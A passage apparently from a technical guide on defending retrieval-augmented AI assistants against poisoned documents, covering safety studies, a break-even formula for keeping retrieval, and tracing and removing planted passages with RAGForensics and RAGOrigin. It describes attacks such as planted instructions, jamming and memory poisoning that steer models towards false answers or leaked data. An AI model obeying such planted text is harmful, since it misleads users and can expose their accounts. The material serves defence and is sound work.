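| Gemma-7B | 3.4 | 2.2 | 15.9 |

Harmful documents were much more dangerous, but they were rare. For Llama-3-8B, the two groups combine as follows:

0.947 × 7.9% + 0.053 × 31.5% = 7.5% + 1.7% = 9.2%

About 82 percent of its unsafe answers therefore came when the documents were harmless. Sometimes the model put harmless information to harmful use, for example by rewriting a text about police GPS trackers as advice on avoiding pursuit. At other times it added unsafe details from its own training, although the prompt told it to use only the documents. An and colleagues suspect that safety training doesn't carry over to summarizing sources. Even one document changed the models' behaviour, and more documents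 made it worse. Gemma's low figures are misleading, because it also refused 22 percent of harmless questions in a separate test.

The experiment changed the instructions along with the documents, so the wording of the prompt might explain part of the effect. Indira Saravanan and Fraser come closer to separating the causes. They asked five models 346 harmful questions under four conditions: no documents, documents that included the answer, documents on the same topic without the answer, and random harmless documents. All five were least safe when the documents included the answer. When the documents were on the topic but lacked the answer, three models were about as safe as without retrieval or safer, one was slightly less safe, and Qwen was clearly less safe. Every model was safest with random documents, so extra text alone doesn't seem to cause the problem.

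The newer study therefore supports the finding about harmless documents for some models but not for most. It covers only five small open models, because asking commercial models the questions would have broken their terms of service. It shows most clearly that retrieving from ordinary sources can be risky, since all the harmful answers came from Wikipedia. The models gave the correct harmful answer to 6 to 26 percent of the questions without documents, and to 41 to 91 percent with a document that contained it.

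An operator can address this without giving up retrieval. The system could first give the model the question without any documents, and search only if the model doesn't refuse. Neither study tested this arrangement, but it should restore most of the closed-book refusals. It would require an extra model call per question.

### The closed-book answer as a fallback or a check

A system can keep retrieval on and use closed-book answers as a fallback. When a filter has removed every passage, the model answers from its own knowledge and tells the user that it found no source. This suits general questions but not questions about a shop's return policy, which the model could only guess.

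The system can check for attacks by comparing the model's answers with and without retrieval. In TrustRAG, this comparison gave most of the protection against a single planted passage. But disagreement is a poor sign of an attack. If retrieval raises accuracy by 20 points, the two answers must differ on at least 20 percent of questions, because retrieval has to correct the model on at least that many. Out of 100,000 questions, there would be at least 20,000 disagreements but perhaps only 80 successful attacks. The check is more useful for a small group of important answers, such as drug doses, where a person can look into every disagreement.

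### What remains after retrieval is off

With retrieval off, users can still paste or upload text that someone else wrote. A customer might upload a PDF of false information from a dishonest repair service, and the model would read it as it reads a retrieved page. Other tools can also return outside text, such as a calendar with invitations from strangers or an order system with a comment field. Operators may not think of these tools as retrieval.

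With retrieval off, the model can also repeat a falsehood it learned in training, with no document store to correct it. Turning retrieval off also doesn't stop the model from repeating itself. The models that kept choosing Einstein as their famous physicist were not retrieving anything. In the shop's invented results, the answers without retrieval included more brands but fewer different claims, so turning retrieval off could increase one kind of variety while reducing another.

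### A break-even calculation

The decision depends on four quantities:

- g, the gain in accuracy from retrieval
- a, the share of questions for which the model receives planted text
- s, the share of those questions on which the attack succeeds
- H, the harm of one successful attack, counted in ordinary wrong answers

Retrieval does more good than harm if

g > a × s × H, or H < g / (a × s)

Suppose retrieval raises accuracy by 20 percentage points, 0.1 percent of questions meet planted text, and 80 percent of those attacks succeed. Then

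0.20 / (0.001 × 0.80) = 250

Out of 100,000 questions, retrieval prevents 20,000 wrong answers and allows 80 successful attacks. Retrieval is worth keeping unless one successful attack is worse than 250 ordinary wrong answers. The 20-point gain in accuracy is close to the 22-point average that the five small models showed with mixed passages, but the other figures are assumptions.

A county's public information assistant answers questions about opening hours and benefits. If a planted falsehood is 20 times as harmful as an ordinary mistake, because an attacker chose it and it misleads in one direction, then 80 of them do as much harm as 1,600 ordinary mistakes. Retrieval prevents 20,000 ordinary mistakes, so the county should leave it on. But if the planted text gives a fraudster's phone number for paying taxes, and each attack is as harmful as 1,000 ordinary mistakes, the total harm equals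 80,000 mistakes, more than retrieval prevents. The county could then answer questions about payments only from its own pages and leave retrieval unchanged for other questions.

A successful attack on an agent that holds passwords or can send email might expose a whole mailbox. If that is as bad as 10,000 wrong answers, the attacks do as much harm as 800,000 wrong answers, or 40 times the benefit. Retrieval would be worthwhile only if the success rate fell from 80 to 2 percent. That is about the rate given earlier for Claude Opus 5 on a test with 15 attempts per case, so a current model might just reach it for planted instructions, but not necessarily for planted falsehoods. Blocking outgoing actions is usually a better choice, because it reduces H. If the agent can't send anything while it reads text from outsiders, the worst result may be a false answer, and the calculation resembles the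 county's.

The formula also works for each source separately. The shop's figures below are invented, based on the assumptions that the gains from different sources can be added together and that 80 percent of attacks succeed.

| Source | Gain in accuracy | Questions that meet planted text | Break-even harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy manual | 14 points | 0.001% | 17,500 |
| Web forums | 4 points | 0.039% | 128 |
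| Product reviews | 2 points | 0.060% | 42 |
| All sources | 20 points | 0.100% | 250 |

If a successful attack is as bad as 100 wrong answers, the shop should keep the manual and the forums and drop the reviews, even though retrieval as a whole is worthwhile. Besides improving accuracy, however, reviews contain opinions that the manual lacks, and the shop would have to add a value for those.

The attack rate is the least certain of the four quantities. The shop can measure the gain with its own questions and the success rate by planting text in a private copy, and it can at least reason about the harm. But the attack rate depends on what attackers decide to do, and a well-made planted passage looks like a legitimate one in the logs. The real cases described earlier don't provide a rate either. Microsoft counted the memory-planting prompts in its email traffic, but not the users' questions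 they affected.

An audit puts only a loose upper limit on the share of answers that draw on planted text. If staff check the passages behind 3,000 randomly chosen answers and find nothing planted, the true rate could still be about 0.1 percent, as in the example. Lowering the limit to 0.01 percent would require checking 30,000 answers. Both limits assume that staff recognize planted text whenever they see it. The rate can also change quickly, because attackers prefer more valuable targets. The operator should therefore repeat the calculation with rates ten times higher and ten times lower. In the example, the break-even harm would be 25 at the higher rate and 2,500 at the lower. If the decision is the same at both rates, uncertainty within that range doesn't affect it.

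### Turning retrieval off after an attack

During an attack, retrieval can do more harm than good even if a successful attack is no worse than an ordinary mistake. When the shop's tester planted the adapted review, 33 of 100 answers about laptops repeated the false recall. With a gain of 20 points from retrieval, the break-even harm for those questions is 0.20 / 0.33, or about 0.6 times the harm of an ordinary mistake. This justifies turning retrieval off for the affected subject at once, but only until the planted text is gone and the rate falls again.

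**Containment** should start by cutting off whatever the attacker could still use. The shop turns off the affected source, blocks the assistant's actions, and stops it from saving or reading notes. Before deleting anything, the shop should copy the document index, the notes and the logs, because it will need them for the next step. Copilot's logs are useful because Microsoft records every web query and links it to the prompt and the answer.

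**Tracing** means finding the passages that caused a known false answer. RAGForensics, which Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Traceback of Poisoning Attacks to Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, introduced, starts from a user's report of a question and its wrong answer:

1. It retrieves the top-k passages for the question.
2. A language model judges, for each passage, whether it pushes towards the reported answer, regardless of whether the answer is true.
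3. The system removes the passages that do and retrieves again.
4. It stops when it has found k passages that the model considers harmless.

The researchers tested the detector on three sets of questions, with 50 wrong answers for each attack. It classified 97.4 to 99.6 percent of passages correctly, missed at most 3.2 percent of planted passages, and wrongly flagged at most 2.7 percent of clean ones. It still worked when the attacker added the right answer to the planted text to disguise it.

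The same method helps distinguish attacks from the model's own errors. After removing the flagged passages, the operator asks the question again. If the wrong answer stays the same, Zhang and colleagues conclude that no attack caused it. A planted passage that the system missed would produce the same result, so the operator should also compare the answer with the closed-book one. Because the judging model ignores whether a claim is true, it will also flag an honest document that is out of date, so a person should decide what to delete.

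RAGForensics works poorly against attacks that make the model refuse. The later RAGOrigin, by an overlapping team, avoids this weakness. Zhang, Xin and colleagues (2025), in *Who Taught the Lie?*, describe how it divides the passages into groups of k, in order of their similarity to the question, and has the model answer from each group. It continues down the ranking until enough groups no longer give the reported answer. It then scores every passage u in the groups it has examined:

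RS(u) = (ES(u) + SC(u) + GC(u)) / 3

ES is the similarity between the embeddings of the passage and the question. SC measures how well their meanings match, and GC measures how strongly the passage leads a model to produce the wrong answer. RAGOrigin puts all three on a common scale by subtracting the average and dividing by the standard deviation. It then sorts the scores into two clusters and treats the passages in the higher one as planted, so nobody has to choose a threshold.

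The table compares the two systems on Natural Questions, with five planted passages per question. It gives the percentage of planted passages that each system missed and the attack's success rate after the flagged passages were removed.

| Attack | RAGForensics: missed | RAGForensics: success after removal | RAGOrigin: missed | RAGOrigin: success after removal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PoisonedRAG, retriever unknown | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
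| Planted instruction to give a false answer | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Jamming | 61 | 68 | 0 | 0 |
| Phantom | 79 | 90 | 0 | 0 |
| AgentPoison | 80 | 93 | 0 | 0 |

Zhang and colleagues explain that planted instructions mislead the judging model in RAGForensics. Across five sets of questions, RAGOrigin wrongly flagged at most 3 percent of clean passages, and no attack succeeded more than 1 percent of the time after the flagged passages were removed. Each trace took about two seconds and cost at most $0.0004, so the shop could process 1,000 reports in about half an hour for at most 40 cents.

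Both systems need a known wrong answer to start from, and many victims never notice one. RAGForensics also can't trace attacks that only aim to make answers wrong in random ways. RAGOrigin's clustering always puts some passages in the higher-scoring group, so it would flag legitimate passages if the wrong answer had some other cause. The operator should confirm that removing the flagged passages changes the answer.

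Sometimes only one sentence in a document is at fault, such as a planted comment in a useful forum thread. *Needle-in-RAG* (2026) presents a system that hides parts of the retrieved text and runs the question again to find the words responsible. It treats removal as a separate decision, since the operator may want to keep the rest of the thread.

**Removal** has to cover every copy. Deleting the original may not be enough, because the agents in Yang and colleagues' tests sometimes retrieved only copies they had written themselves. If each note lists the texts the assistant had read, the shop can delete exactly the notes that came from the planted review. Without those lists, the safest choice is to delete every note saved since the review appeared. The shop needs to check stored copies of web pages, and articles the assistant wrote in that period, in the same way. It must also close the path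 that let the text in, or the attacker can post the review again.

**Retesting** uses the reported question, several rewordings of it, and related questions from the logs. A few clean answers prove little if the attack worked only some of the time. If an attack that succeeds a third of the time is still active, there is about a 2 percent chance of getting ten clean answers in a row. If it succeeds 5 percent of the time, the tester needs 59 clean answers in a row to bring the chance of missing it below 5 percent. The tester should also put the original planted text back into the private copy, through the same path as before, to confirm that the repair now stops it.

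The shop can turn retrieval back on one source at a time, starting with those that few people can write to. It would restore the policy manual first, probably within hours, and the case notes and reviews later. It should restore the assistant's permission to act last, after the assistant has run for some time with reviews but without access to orders. The shop should write down these conditions when it turns retrieval off, so that a measure meant for a few days doesn't become permanent because nobody is responsible for ending it.

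Researchers have paid little attention to recovery. Xu and colleagues assign four defence papers to the document store, and between them these cover its integrity, the origin of texts and the repair of damage. Published tests of tracing also start from attacks that the researchers planted themselves, so an operator should rehearse the whole sequence on a private copy before a real attack.
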